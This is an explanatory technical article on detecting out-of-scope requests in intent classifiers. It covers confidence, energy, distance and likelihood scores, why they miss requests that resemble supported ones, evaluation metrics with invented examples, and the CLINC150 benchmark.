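# Detecting out-of-scope requests in text classifiers when they resemble supported ones

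## What it means for a request to be out of scope

Task-oriented dialogue systems, the programs behind bank chat windows and voice assistants, can carry out only a fixed list of actions. Researchers call the action or answer a user wants an intent, such as checking a balance or transferring money. A request is in scope if its intent is on the system's list and out of scope (OOS) if it is not. Users seldom know the list, so they ask for things that are not on it. OOS detection is the task of recognising these requests. This is usually easy when a request is about an unrelated subject, but harder when it resembles something the system supports. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a new detector, still describes OOS detection as a key challenge for such systems.

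*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019), which introduced the widely used CLINC150 dataset, illustrates the task with a personal finance assistant. A user first asks for a balance, a supported intent, and the assistant answers correctly. The user then asks for something the assistant cannot do, but the assistant mistakes this for a supported request and gives an unrelated answer. When the user makes another unsupported request, the assistant recognises it as out of scope and gives a fallback reply, a stock message saying that it cannot help.

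When a system treats an out-of-scope request as a supported one, Larson and colleagues note, the user gets a completely wrong response and the system may also perform an action nobody asked for. Their illustration omits the opposite mistake, giving the fallback reply to a supported request, which they consider milder because the fallback prompts the user to try again or explains what the system covers. That ranking makes sense for an assistant that moves money, but it is less clearly right for one that only answers questions, where a wrong answer does little damage and repeated needless refusals drive people away. Correct rejections are also useful to developers because they show which features users expect but don't find.

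### Why a classifier always picks something

The component that makes these choices is an intent classifier, a text classifier whose labels are the K supported intents. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, set out the usual chain. An encoder, which is a pretrained language model such as BERT, turns the utterance u into an embedding h, a vector of 768 numbers. A final layer multiplies that vector by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a learned offset b, which yields one raw score per intent. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores:

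p(y | u) = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax produces K probabilities that sum to one, one for each intent, and the classifier returns the intent with the largest. It reserves no probability for "none of these". With four intents, the largest probability is at least 25% whatever the user typed, and it can be far higher because softmax depends only on the differences between the intents' raw scores. In an assistant with three intents, for example, raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the first intent a probability of 79%. Both a question about money and a question about the weather can produce those scores.

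This design reflects the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the closed-world assumption and drops it in its formal definition of the detection task. The training examples carry labels from 1 to K, the test examples carry labels from 1 to K + 1, and the aim is to find a function f that minimizes the expected rate of errors, f(x) ≠ y, over the test distribution. Label K + 1 covers every input that belongs to none of the K classes, so it may include any number of unrelated intents. In the most common version of the task, the training set has no examples of it.

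A developer therefore has to add a rejection rule. The simplest rule returns the top intent if its probability exceeds a threshold δ and otherwise declares the request out of scope. When used as a confidence score, the top intent's probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Larson and colleagues also tested two rules that learn from examples of OOS requests. One adds an extra intent to the classifier and trains it on those examples. The other uses a separate binary classifier to sort requests into in scope and out of scope before they reach the intent classifier. Both need a carefully curated set of OOS requests. A threshold works with any model that produces a probability, though someone still has to choose its value.

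### Near and far, meaning and style

Out-of-scope (OOS) requests differ in how closely they resemble supported ones. A far OOS request is on a topic that no supported intent covers. "How are my sports teams doing", an OOS example from Larson and colleagues, is far for a banking assistant. A near OOS request shares its topic, words or phrasing with a supported intent. Zhang and colleagues built such cases by removing intents from a banking system's list. In one case, the system supports questions about how much a bill comes to ("bill_balance") but no longer supports questions about when it is due ("bill_due"), so "What day do I have to pay my water bill" is a near OOS request.

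How near a request is to the supported ones thus depends on the list of supported intents. If "bill_due" were put back on the list, the water-bill question would be in scope with the same wording. This explains a disagreement over the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150. Larson and colleagues describe them as similar in style, and often in topic, to the supported queries, which cover 150 intents in ten domains. Zhang and colleagues compare the same queries with only a bank's intents and treat them as far, because hardly any in the sample they checked had to do with banking. Nearness is also a matter of degree. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, cites recent studies that treat the change in meaning as continuous and split their test data by its size.

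A different distinction asks what has changed between the training data and the new request. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text in two. Semantic features vary with the label: in a film review, words such as "best" and "beautifully" go with a positive verdict. Background features have the same distribution whatever the label, as genre does. If φₛ stands for the semantic features, φ_b for the background features and y for the label, then

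p(φₛ | y) ≠ p(φₛ), while p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b).

Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the semantic features, usually because a new class appears. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in the distribution of the background features, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, where the words of praise are roughly the same but "book" replaces "movie". A bank's assistant trained on tidy sentences would face background shift if a customer wrote "yo whats left in my checking". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this split is a simplification and that both shifts often occur together. They classify each case by whichever shift is more prominent.

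An intent classifier should respond to the two shifts in opposite ways. *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) argues that a system should detect unsupported intents and generalise to supported intents that arrive in unfamiliar form. "Covariate shift" here is another name for background shift. The slangy question about the checking account is in scope, so rejecting it is an error. Yet much of the research on text classifiers in general counts background-shifted inputs among those a detector should flag. A method can do well on a test built this way by flagging requests that a bank would want answered.

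Near versus far and semantic versus background are therefore separate distinctions, though writers often conflate them. The water-bill question and the question about sports teams both belong to new classes, but the first is near in wording and the second is far. The slangy balance request belongs to an old class, although its wording may be further from the training sentences than that of the water-bill question. If it is, a detector that relies on surface resemblance will wrongly rank the balance request as more likely to be out of scope.

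The literature uses the label "near" loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) applies it to data that arise from either kind of shift: withheld newsgroup topics in one test, and business reviews against film reviews in another. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) run one experiment on degrees of similarity, judged by human intuition, and another on types of shift. Even so, their "near" group combines news headlines from withheld categories with tweets on similar topics but in a very different style, so a result for the whole group cannot be attributed to meaning alone. An OOS request, as defined at the start, always involves a semantic shift because it belongs to a class the system lacks. Accordingly, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) classify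 the OOS queries of CLINC150 as semantic shift in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

### One task under many names

The task has several names. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, call it "out-of-scope intent detection" and call the unsupported utterances "outliers". *Beyond the Known* (2024), a study of large language models, uses "out-of-domain intent detection" for the task and "unknown" for the answer the model should give when no supported intent fits. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, use the term "open intents", and Rashwan and colleagues place the task within "open-set intent recognition". Outside dialogue research, Lang and colleagues list anomaly detection, novelty detection and open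 set recognition as aliases that differ in experimental details.

"Out-of-domain" is the most misleading of these names, because a near OOS request is within the domain. Zhang and colleagues call near requests "in-domain out-of-scope", or ID-OOS, and far ones "out-of-domain out-of-scope", or OOD-OOS. These abbreviations are ambiguous, because ID can also stand for "in-distribution" and OOD for "out-of-distribution". An ID-OOS request is in-domain but out of distribution, as Lang and colleagues use the phrase.

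Some papers define out-of-scope requests differently. *GOLD* (Chen and Yu, 2021) includes gibberish and ambiguous utterances, even when the ambiguous ones come from the same distribution as the training data. Rejecting a vague but supported request is therefore correct under that definition but an error under the one used here.

### Measuring detection

This example uses an invented banking assistant with four intents (balance, transfer, pay a bill, report fraud) and a confidence threshold of 0.70. The assistant receives ten requests, six of them in scope. The confidence values are also invented.

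| No. | Utterance | Correct label | Classifier's top intent | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | how much is in my checking account | balance | balance | 0.97 |
| 2 | send 50 dollars to my savings | transfer | transfer | 0.95 |
| 3 | pay the electric bill | pay a bill | pay a bill | 0.92 |
| 4 | is there enough left for rent | balance | pay a bill | 0.80 |
| 5 | put half my paycheck aside | transfer | transfer | 0.62 |
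| 6 | who took 30 dollars from me in Reno | report fraud | report fraud | 0.55 |
| 7 | what day do I have to pay my water bill | OOS (near) | pay a bill | 0.93 |
| 8 | freeze my account | OOS (near) | report fraud | 0.58 |
| 9 | how are my sports teams doing | OOS (far) | balance | 0.40 |
| 10 | play some jazz | OOS (far) | transfer | 0.30 |

In-scope accuracy is the share of in-scope requests that are assigned the right intent. Zhang and colleagues count a rejected in-scope request as wrong. Here requests 1 to 3 are right, request 4 gets the wrong intent, and requests 5 and 6 are rejected because they fall below the threshold, so accuracy is 3 out of 6, or 50%. OOS recall is the share of OOS requests that the system rejects. It rejects three of the four, missing the water-bill question, so recall is 75%. OOS precision is the share of rejected requests that are out of scope. Three of the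 five rejected requests are, so precision is 60%.

All three numbers change with the threshold. Zhang and colleagues choose the value that maximises the sum of in-scope accuracy and OOS recall on a development set, which is made up of labelled examples kept apart from the final test. On these ten requests, this rule gives a threshold of about 0.60, which accepts request 5, raises accuracy to 67% and leaves recall at 75%.

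Precision also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the assistant receives the same four OOS requests but ten times as many in-scope ones, with the same spread of confidence values. At the 0.70 threshold, it rejects 20 in-scope requests along with three OOS ones, so precision drops from 60% to 13%, while accuracy and recall don't change. A precision figure from a test set with many OOS requests may therefore be a poor guide to the precision of a deployed assistant that receives few.

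AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOS request gets a more suspicious score, here a lower confidence, than a randomly chosen in-scope one. Guessing yields 50% and perfect separation 100%. Six in-scope and four OOS requests make 24 pairs. Requests 9 and 10 each score below all six in-scope requests, request 8 scores below five of them, and request 7 below only two. So 19 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 79%. For the two far requests alone it is 100%, but for the two near ones it is 7 out of 12, or 58%, which is not much better than guessing. A test set of mostly far requests will therefore produce a high AUROC even if the detector is nearly useless on near ones.

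A good AUROC also does not determine which threshold to use. Khosla and Gangadharaiah note that detectors based on distances between embeddings have strong AUROC, but that setting their thresholds is a practical problem.

The false alarm rate at 95% recall is instead the share of in-scope requests that the system rejects when the threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the OOS ones. With four OOS requests, 95% means all four, so the system has to reject everything with a confidence of 0.93 or less. That includes in-scope requests 3 to 6, so the false alarm rate is 4 out of 6, or 67%. The water-bill question alone accounts for much of that rate.

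Papers differ on which class counts as "positive" in this last measure, which changes what it measures. Arora and colleagues treat the out-of-distribution class as positive and report the measure just described as FAR95. Lang and colleagues note that in-distribution inputs are usually the positive class. Their FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is then the share of OOS requests accepted when the system accepts at least 95% of in-scope ones. To accept all six in-scope requests in the table, the threshold has to fall below 0.55. Two of the four OOS requests are then accepted, giving 50%, compared with 67% under the other convention. Baran and colleagues define FPR@95 without specifying the positive class. AUROC is the same under either convention, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels, so it is safer to compare across papers.

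## Why confidence and distance scores miss similar requests: the theory

A detector compares a score with a threshold. The score usually comes from the classifier's output, the position of the request's embedding, or the probability that a language model gives the sentence. The formulas for these scores help explain why they often catch a request on an unrelated topic but miss one phrased like a supported intent. They also show that some misses would remain even with a perfectly trained classifier.

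### Scores from the classifier's output

Researchers call the classifier's raw scores logits. If f_k is the logit of intent k, the maximum softmax probability is

MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses only the denominator:

S_energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j).

For both scores a low value is suspicious. (The paper defines energy as the negative of S_energy, so there a high energy is suspicious. It also includes a temperature, which equals 1 here.)

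As an invented example, take a banking assistant with three intents: bill_balance, transfer and account balance. It does not support bill_due.

| Request | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| what day is my water bill due | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 6.02 |
| how are my sports teams doing | 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.37 | 2.00 |
| the water-bill question with 8 subtracted from every logit | −2, −6, −7 | 0.98 | −1.98 |

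The sports question scores barely above one third, the minimum a three-intent classifier can give its top choice, so almost any threshold rejects it. The water-bill question scores 0.98 because MSP measures only how strongly the wording favours one intent over the others, and this wording heavily favours bill_balance over transfer and account balance.

The last row shows what MSP leaves out. Subtracting 8 from every logit doesn't change the differences between them, so MSP stays at 0.98, but the energy score drops by 8. Liu and colleagues express the relation as an identity:

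log MSP(x) = max_k f_k − S_energy(x).

In-distribution inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. The energy score can recover it, but only if the logits are lower for unfamiliar requests. In the first row they aren't, and the energy score, like MSP, ranks the water-bill question as more familiar than the sports question.

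Whether logits fall on near requests has to be measured, and the original experiments provide little evidence. Liu and colleagues used a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the energy score cut the average share of outside images accepted from 51% to 33%. The outside images came from six datasets of textures, scenes and house numbers, and most were far from the training classes. AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

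The paper also claims that the energy score is aligned with the density of the input, roughly how common such inputs are in the training distribution. It argues that training pushes energy down on the training examples, but this describes a tendency and doesn't prove the claim. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to all of a request's logits leaves those probabilities unchanged, even if the amount differs from request to request. Two networks can therefore have identical probabilities and training loss but very different energy scores.

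Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection to this family of scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Scores computed from logits measure label uncertainty, or doubt about which supported class is correct, but a detector has to determine whether any supported class is correct. A customer who writes "move money for the gas bill" may leave the classifier split between a transfer and a bill payment, even though the bank supports both. The water-bill question leaves little doubt about which supported intent fits best, but that intent is still wrong. Li and colleagues tested whether scores confuse ambiguous supported inputs with unsupported ones, using pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that contain objects from several classes. Logit-based scores separated these pictures from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only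 about 60%.

They also report a test on text, which is harder to interpret. A language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the confidence threshold was set so that it accepted 95% of examples from its own dataset. At that threshold, it also accepted over 92% of the examples from two other datasets. One of the two, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confident answers there may well be correct.

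### Scores from distances and from a language model

Distance scores ignore the final layer and look at where the embedding h lies. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, use

d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean embedding of the training requests for intent c. The matrix Σ is a single covariance shared by all intents: it describes how far, and in which directions, training requests scatter around their own intent's mean. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for more in a direction where in-scope requests hardly vary. A high value is suspicious.

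Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this invented example uses two to show the arithmetic. Let Σ be diag(1, 0.04), so the variance is 1 along the first axis and 0.04 along the second. The nearest centre is that of bill_balance, at (3, 0). The water-bill question is at (3.5, 0.1) and the sports question is at (1, 1).

- Water bill: 0.5²/1 + 0.1²/0.04 = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5
- Sports: 2²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 4 + 25 = 29

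The average squared distance of in-scope requests from their own centre equals the number of dimensions, here 2. The sports question's distance makes it easy to detect. The water-bill question, however, is closer to the centre than the average bill_balance request. If bill_balance requests follow a Gaussian distribution, about 78% of them lie farther out. A threshold strict enough to reject the water-bill question would reject all of those requests too.

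Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption that each intent forms one Gaussian cloud. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, scale every embedding to length 1 and compute

S_kNN(x) = −‖z − z_k‖,

where z is the scaled embedding of the request and z_k that of its k-th nearest training example. If k is 1 and the nearest training request for both questions sits exactly at (3, 0), the water-bill question is 0.03 away after scaling and the sports question 0.77. Dropping the Gaussian assumption doesn't help when the embeddings themselves are close.

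A language model provides a score that needs no intent labels. It assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and the log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum

log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

Long sentences get low totals simply because they have more terms. To correct for that, Arora and colleagues average over the T tokens in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*:

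s(x) = exp{(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})}.

They call this score "PPL", for perplexity, but the printed formula omits the minus sign inside the exponential, so it gives the reciprocal of ordinary perplexity. If every token has probability 0.1, the printed score is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. The printed formula fits their rule that a low score marks an input as out of distribution. Anyone who uses the perplexity that standard software returns has to reverse that rule.

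Likelihood has the same weakness with near requests. The bank's in-scope sentences would include many about water bills, so a model trained on them would probably assign a high likelihood to "what day is my water bill due", which shares most of its words with them.

### What class probabilities leave out

Arora and colleagues derive a general reason for what MSP can and cannot detect. With φₛ for a text's semantic features and φ_b for its background features, Bayes' rule gives

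p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)
= p(φ_b | y) p(φₛ | y) p(y)
∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y).

The last step works because p(φ_b | y) equals p(φ_b), which is the same for every label and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The probability of each intent therefore depends only on the semantic features, while a language model's likelihood also depends on φ_b.

The middle step relies on an unstated assumption that the two kinds of feature are independent within each label. The paper assumes only that they are independent overall and that the background is independent of the label, which does not guarantee the step. Suppose that "sick" appears in all positive informal film reviews and no negative ones, but in half of the positive and half of the negative formal reviews. If half the reviews in each style are positive, then style is independent of the label and also of whether "sick" appears. Yet the presence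 or absence of "sick" determines the label in an informal review and provides no information about it in a formal one, so p(y | x) depends on style. The derivation is valid with the extra assumption, but real language often violates that assumption.

None of the example assistant's three intents involves asking for a date, so the feature "asks for a date" takes the same value for every supported label. By the formula, it therefore counts as background rather than semantic, even though it is what separates the near request, bill_due, from the supported bill_balance. Arora and colleagues would still call the water-bill question a semantic shift because it belongs to a new class. But the derivation does not determine what the classifier should output for it. No supported intent produces a request for a date, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The 0.98 in the example comes from how the trained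 network extrapolates, which depends on its architecture and training.

Arora and colleagues built a simulation in which the true probabilities are known, so they could study the two shifts without errors from imperfect training. Each input has 200 features, and two equally likely classes follow Gaussian distributions with unit variance. The semantic features average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the background features average 0 in both. The optimal classifier is linear and gives the background features zero weight.

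For background shift, they added a constant to the background features of the test inputs. This cannot affect the classifier's confidence, so its AUROC stays at chance however large the constant is, while the true density detects larger shifts better. For semantic shift, they used 40 semantic and 160 background features and varied the overlap rate r, the share of semantic features that the in-distribution and outside data have in common. Confidence generally detected this shift better than density did. Both were nearly perfect with no overlap and fell to chance with complete overlap.

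They write that a larger r means a stronger semantic shift, but this seems to be a slip. By their formula, a larger r means more shared features and hence a weaker shift, and their account of the results agrees with the formula. Near requests therefore correspond to a high r, where both scores do badly even though the simulation gives them the exact probabilities. The simulation shows this only for Gaussian features and does not measure how much overlap real requests have.

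### How overlap limits every score

Under a simple assumption, the overlap between two sets of scores translates directly into AUROC. Suppose a detector's scores follow a Gaussian distribution for in-scope requests and another for out-of-scope ones, with equal variance and with means d standard deviations apart. For a random pair of requests, one of each kind, the difference between the two scores has mean d and variance 2, so the chance of ranking them correctly is

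AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The false alarm rate at 95% recall follows from the same assumption.

| Separation d | AUROC | In-scope requests rejected at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 87% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 10% |

With the overlap that an AUROC of 76% implies, the system has to reject three quarters of the requests it supports to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests. At an AUROC of 98%, it still has to reject one in ten.

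If the embeddings overlap, a better formula can recover only part of the loss. In the two-dimensional example, if bill_due questions scatter around (3.5, 0.1) with the same covariance as bill_balance questions around (3, 0), the squared Mahalanobis distance between the centres is 0.5, so d is about 0.71. The best possible ranking from these embeddings alone uses the ratio of the two densities and has an AUROC of 69%. The Mahalanobis score reaches only 56% because it measures how far a request is from the centre and ignores the direction. Using the direction would require knowing where bill_due questions lie.

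Li and colleagues measured both losses in image classifiers. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both in-distribution and outside images, and treated the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no method based on the same features could remove. They then limited the Mahalanobis score to the directions most useful for a given outside dataset, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unsupported requests will arrive can't apply this method directly. The oracle's AUROC is only an estimate of the limit, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the two groups better.

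In their clearest case of overlap, which resembles the water-bill question, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then tested it on dogs. A network can separate cats from vehicles without the features that separate cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above guessing.

More in-scope training data does not necessarily help. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how much the predictions of plausible models differ for a request. Li and colleagues point out that these differences vanish as in-scope data accumulates, even though unsupported inputs still exist. In a small experiment with three image classes, they found that detection based on these differences got worse as the training set grew.

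A perfect model of in-scope language would not remove the problem either, because a low density does not necessarily mean a high chance of being out of scope. The odds that x is out of scope depend on the ratio p(x | OOS) / p(x | in scope), and likelihood scores use only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussians of variance 1, one with mean 0 for the in-distribution data and one with mean 2 for the outside data. A model centred on 0 describes the in-distribution data exactly, and its density gives an AUROC of about 86%. A model centred far to the left describes the data very badly, but it ranks inputs by how far right they lie, which gives 92%, the maximum for these two distributions. The wrong model scores higher only because the outside data happen to lie on the right, and it would fail if they lay on the left.

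### Why fine-tuning may discard the feature that matters

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the supported intents rewards only features that help tell those intents apart. The fine-tuned model may map unfamiliar inputs to the same parts of the embedding space as in-distribution inputs, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) and related work call feature collapse. If two requests have the same embedding, any score computed from that embedding is the same for both. A developer cannot detect feature collapse from ordinary accuracy. In a two-class toy problem, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks that classify equally well, even though one has collapsed features.

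Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for an idealised learner. The proof uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are independent. An input x consists of class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which are independent of them. The learner turns x into a representation z by minimising

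I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

a loss that penalises information kept about the input and rewards information about the label. The proof considers only representations that keep everything x reveals about y. All of these have the same I(z; y), so the one that wins is the one that holds the least information in total. Class features alone are enough to reach that minimum. A representation that also depended on x_d would have to carry extra information or lose some about the label, and therefore I(x_d; z) = 0.

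The same reasoning applies to any feature that varies in training without affecting the label, such as which utility company a customer names. It does not quite cover the feature that matters for the water-bill question, "asks for a date", because that feature never varies in the training data. It therefore has zero mutual information with everything else in that data, and the idealised learner neither loses nor gains by keeping it. It is plausible that real networks ignore such features, but the theorem does not prove it.

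Ordinary training also differs from the idealised loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice, and for partial loss they turn to Fano's inequality, which links information to the lowest possible error rate. For a yes-or-no question with equal odds it reads

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I,

where e is the error rate, I is the information in bits that the embedding carries about the answer, and H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If an embedding carries 0.1 bits about whether a request is in scope, any detector that uses it errs at least 32% of the time on an even mix. With 0.5 bits the minimum is 11%. This result holds for any embedding, whatever training produced it.

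Yang and colleagues tested only images and acknowledge that their experiments don't directly measure I(x_d; z). Although good detection proves that a representation contains information about the domain, poor detection may only mean that the score fails to use it. Their results suggest that much of the information remains. On images from foreign domains, the same fine-tuned DINOv2 network had an average AUROC of 82.0% with MSP and 93.4% with the Mahalanobis score, whereas complete collapse would have left both at chance.

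Fine-tuning can also help with near inputs. In the same experiments, nearest-neighbour distance on DINOv2 without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 99.6% on foreign domains but only 65.1% on withheld classes from the training domain. After fine-tuning, the figures were 91.0% and 75.8%. Uppaal and colleagues found the same pattern in text in 2023 with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance on withheld news categories from 81.6% to 92.5%, but weakened detection of texts from other datasets. They attribute this to the pretrained model placing a whole domain in one cluster, where supported and unsupported classes overlap, and fine-tuning splitting it into separate clusters by class. An unsupported request may then fall between these clusters.

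Feature collapse cannot be the whole explanation, because on its own it would make near detection worse after fine-tuning. More plausibly, fine-tuning strengthens the features that distinguish supported intents and neglects the rest. It should therefore help detect a new intent that differs from the supported ones in the strengthened features, but do little when the network never had to learn the relevant difference to tell supported intents apart, as with bill_due.

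### Distance awareness and its limits

One response is to make the network preserve distances between inputs. Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if it can properly quantify how far a new input is from the training data, and argue that good uncertainty estimates require this. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, give a fuller treatment. They ask which prediction minimises the loss in the worst case, when the labels of out-of-domain inputs may be anything. The answer is a mixture:

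p(y | x) = p(y | x, in domain) · p(in domain) + uniform · p(out of domain).

In the banking example, the classifier gives bill_balance a score of 0.98. If the request has a 10% chance of being in domain, the mixture lowers this score to about 0.40, but if the model estimates the chance at 95%, the score is still 0.95. The formula therefore depends on an accurate estimate of whether the request is in domain, which is what a detector is meant to determine.

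The optimality result also does not cover near requests. A footnote in the 2022 paper states that the analysis assumes an adversarial out-of-domain distribution and classes with clearly different meanings. It excludes related classes, such as pickup trucks and trucks. A bill's due date and its amount are related in much the same way.

In practice, methods of this kind usually constrain the network f that computes the embedding, so that for any two inputs

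L₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x₁, x₂).

Mathematicians call this a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound stops the network from mapping distant inputs to the same place. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing drastic changes in the features (*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, 2023). Many of these methods aim for small Lipschitz constants, but *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) uses a theorem about Gaussian inputs to argue that small constants concentrate the outputs around their mean and so increase collapse.

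The lower bound guarantees very little for near requests. If L₁ is 0.5 and two sentences are 0.2 apart as inputs, the bound guarantees only that their embeddings are at least 0.1 apart, which is negligible if requests within one intent typically differ by 1. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on the input distance d. Counting changed words would put "how much is my water bill" close to "what day is my water bill due". In the 2022 paper, the distance is meant to reflect meaning. Such a distance could separate the two requests only if it already registers the difference between an amount and a date. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance can be difficult to choose for high-dimensional data.

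Preserving more features can also hurt performance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports image experiments in which bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. But a digit classifier that was made to encode colour performed worse on coloured digits. Colour is irrelevant to which digit an image shows, much as slang is irrelevant to whether a customer wants a balance. A network that keeps every difference between requests will keep the date in the water-bill question, but also the slang in "yo whats left in my checking", and the in-scope training data doesn't show that the date is the difference that should lead to a rejection.

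## Standard benchmarks: CLINC150 and the detectors tested on it

Much of the published evidence on how often detectors miss out-of-scope (OOS) requests comes from CLINC150, the dataset that Larson and colleagues released in 2019. In the original experiments, the best classifier with a confidence threshold let through almost half of the OOS queries. Two years later, Podolskiy and colleagues reported a detector that ranked the same queries almost perfectly. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups measured detection, and some comes from better models. Both results also depend on which queries the dataset contains.

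### How Larson and colleagues built the dataset

Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers 20 cents a task to write the queries. In a "scoping" task, workers wrote questions and commands they would give an AI assistant in a given topic domain. The researchers sorted the results by hand into 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel, and kitchen and dining. To collect more wordings of each intent, they asked workers to paraphrase a given phrase or respond to a scenario, such as needing to book a flight. Each intent has 100 training queries, about what a team with a limited budget could gather, plus 20 for validation and 30 for testing, for a total of 22,500 in-scope queries. According to the notes that accompany the data, all the queries are in English and each expresses a single intent.

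The 1,200 OOS queries came from two sources. Some were workers' mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none of them. The researchers collected the rest by reusing the scoping and scenario tasks with prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, taking at most four queries from any one prompt. These prompts were aimed at OOS topics, but only about 69% of the resulting queries were out of scope. An assistant with 150 intents covers much of what people think to ask, so someone who knew the whole list had to check every query. The final set has 100 OOS queries for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

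Queries from the two sources probably differ in how hard they are to detect. A worker's mistake began as an attempt at a supported intent and is likely to resemble it, whereas a query about a Wikipedia topic has no such link. Larson and colleagues report recall for both kinds together, so their results don't show whether the mistakes were harder to detect.

CLINC150 keeps all in-scope queries from one worker in the same split, because workers tend to reuse phrasings, and near-copies of training queries would make the test too easy. The OOS queries are split by prompt for a similar reason. All queries are in lower case, with punctuation removed from the end of sentences. Since the in-scope and OOS queries came from the same kind of crowd work and went through the same clean-up, a detector gets little help from differences in style.

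### Three rejection rules and what they caught

Larson and colleagues compared the three rejection rules described at the start: a 151st intent, a confidence threshold, and a two-stage system with a separate binary classifier. They combined these with classifiers ranging from a linear support vector machine (SVM) on word counts to BERT, and with two development platforms, Google's DialogFlow and Rasa. The table shows some of the results.

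| Rejection rule | Classifier | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151st intent, 100 OOS training queries | BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 151st intent, 250 OOS training queries | BERT | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| 151st intent, 250 OOS training queries | Rasa | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Threshold | BERT | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Threshold | SVM | 88.2% | 18.0% |
| Two stages, in-scope training data cut to 1,000 | BERT | 94.4% | 46.5% |
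| Two stages, Wikipedia sentences added | BERT | 96.0% | 40.4% |

BERT with a threshold assigned the right intent to 96.2% of in-scope queries but rejected only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. No combination in the study rejected more than 66%.

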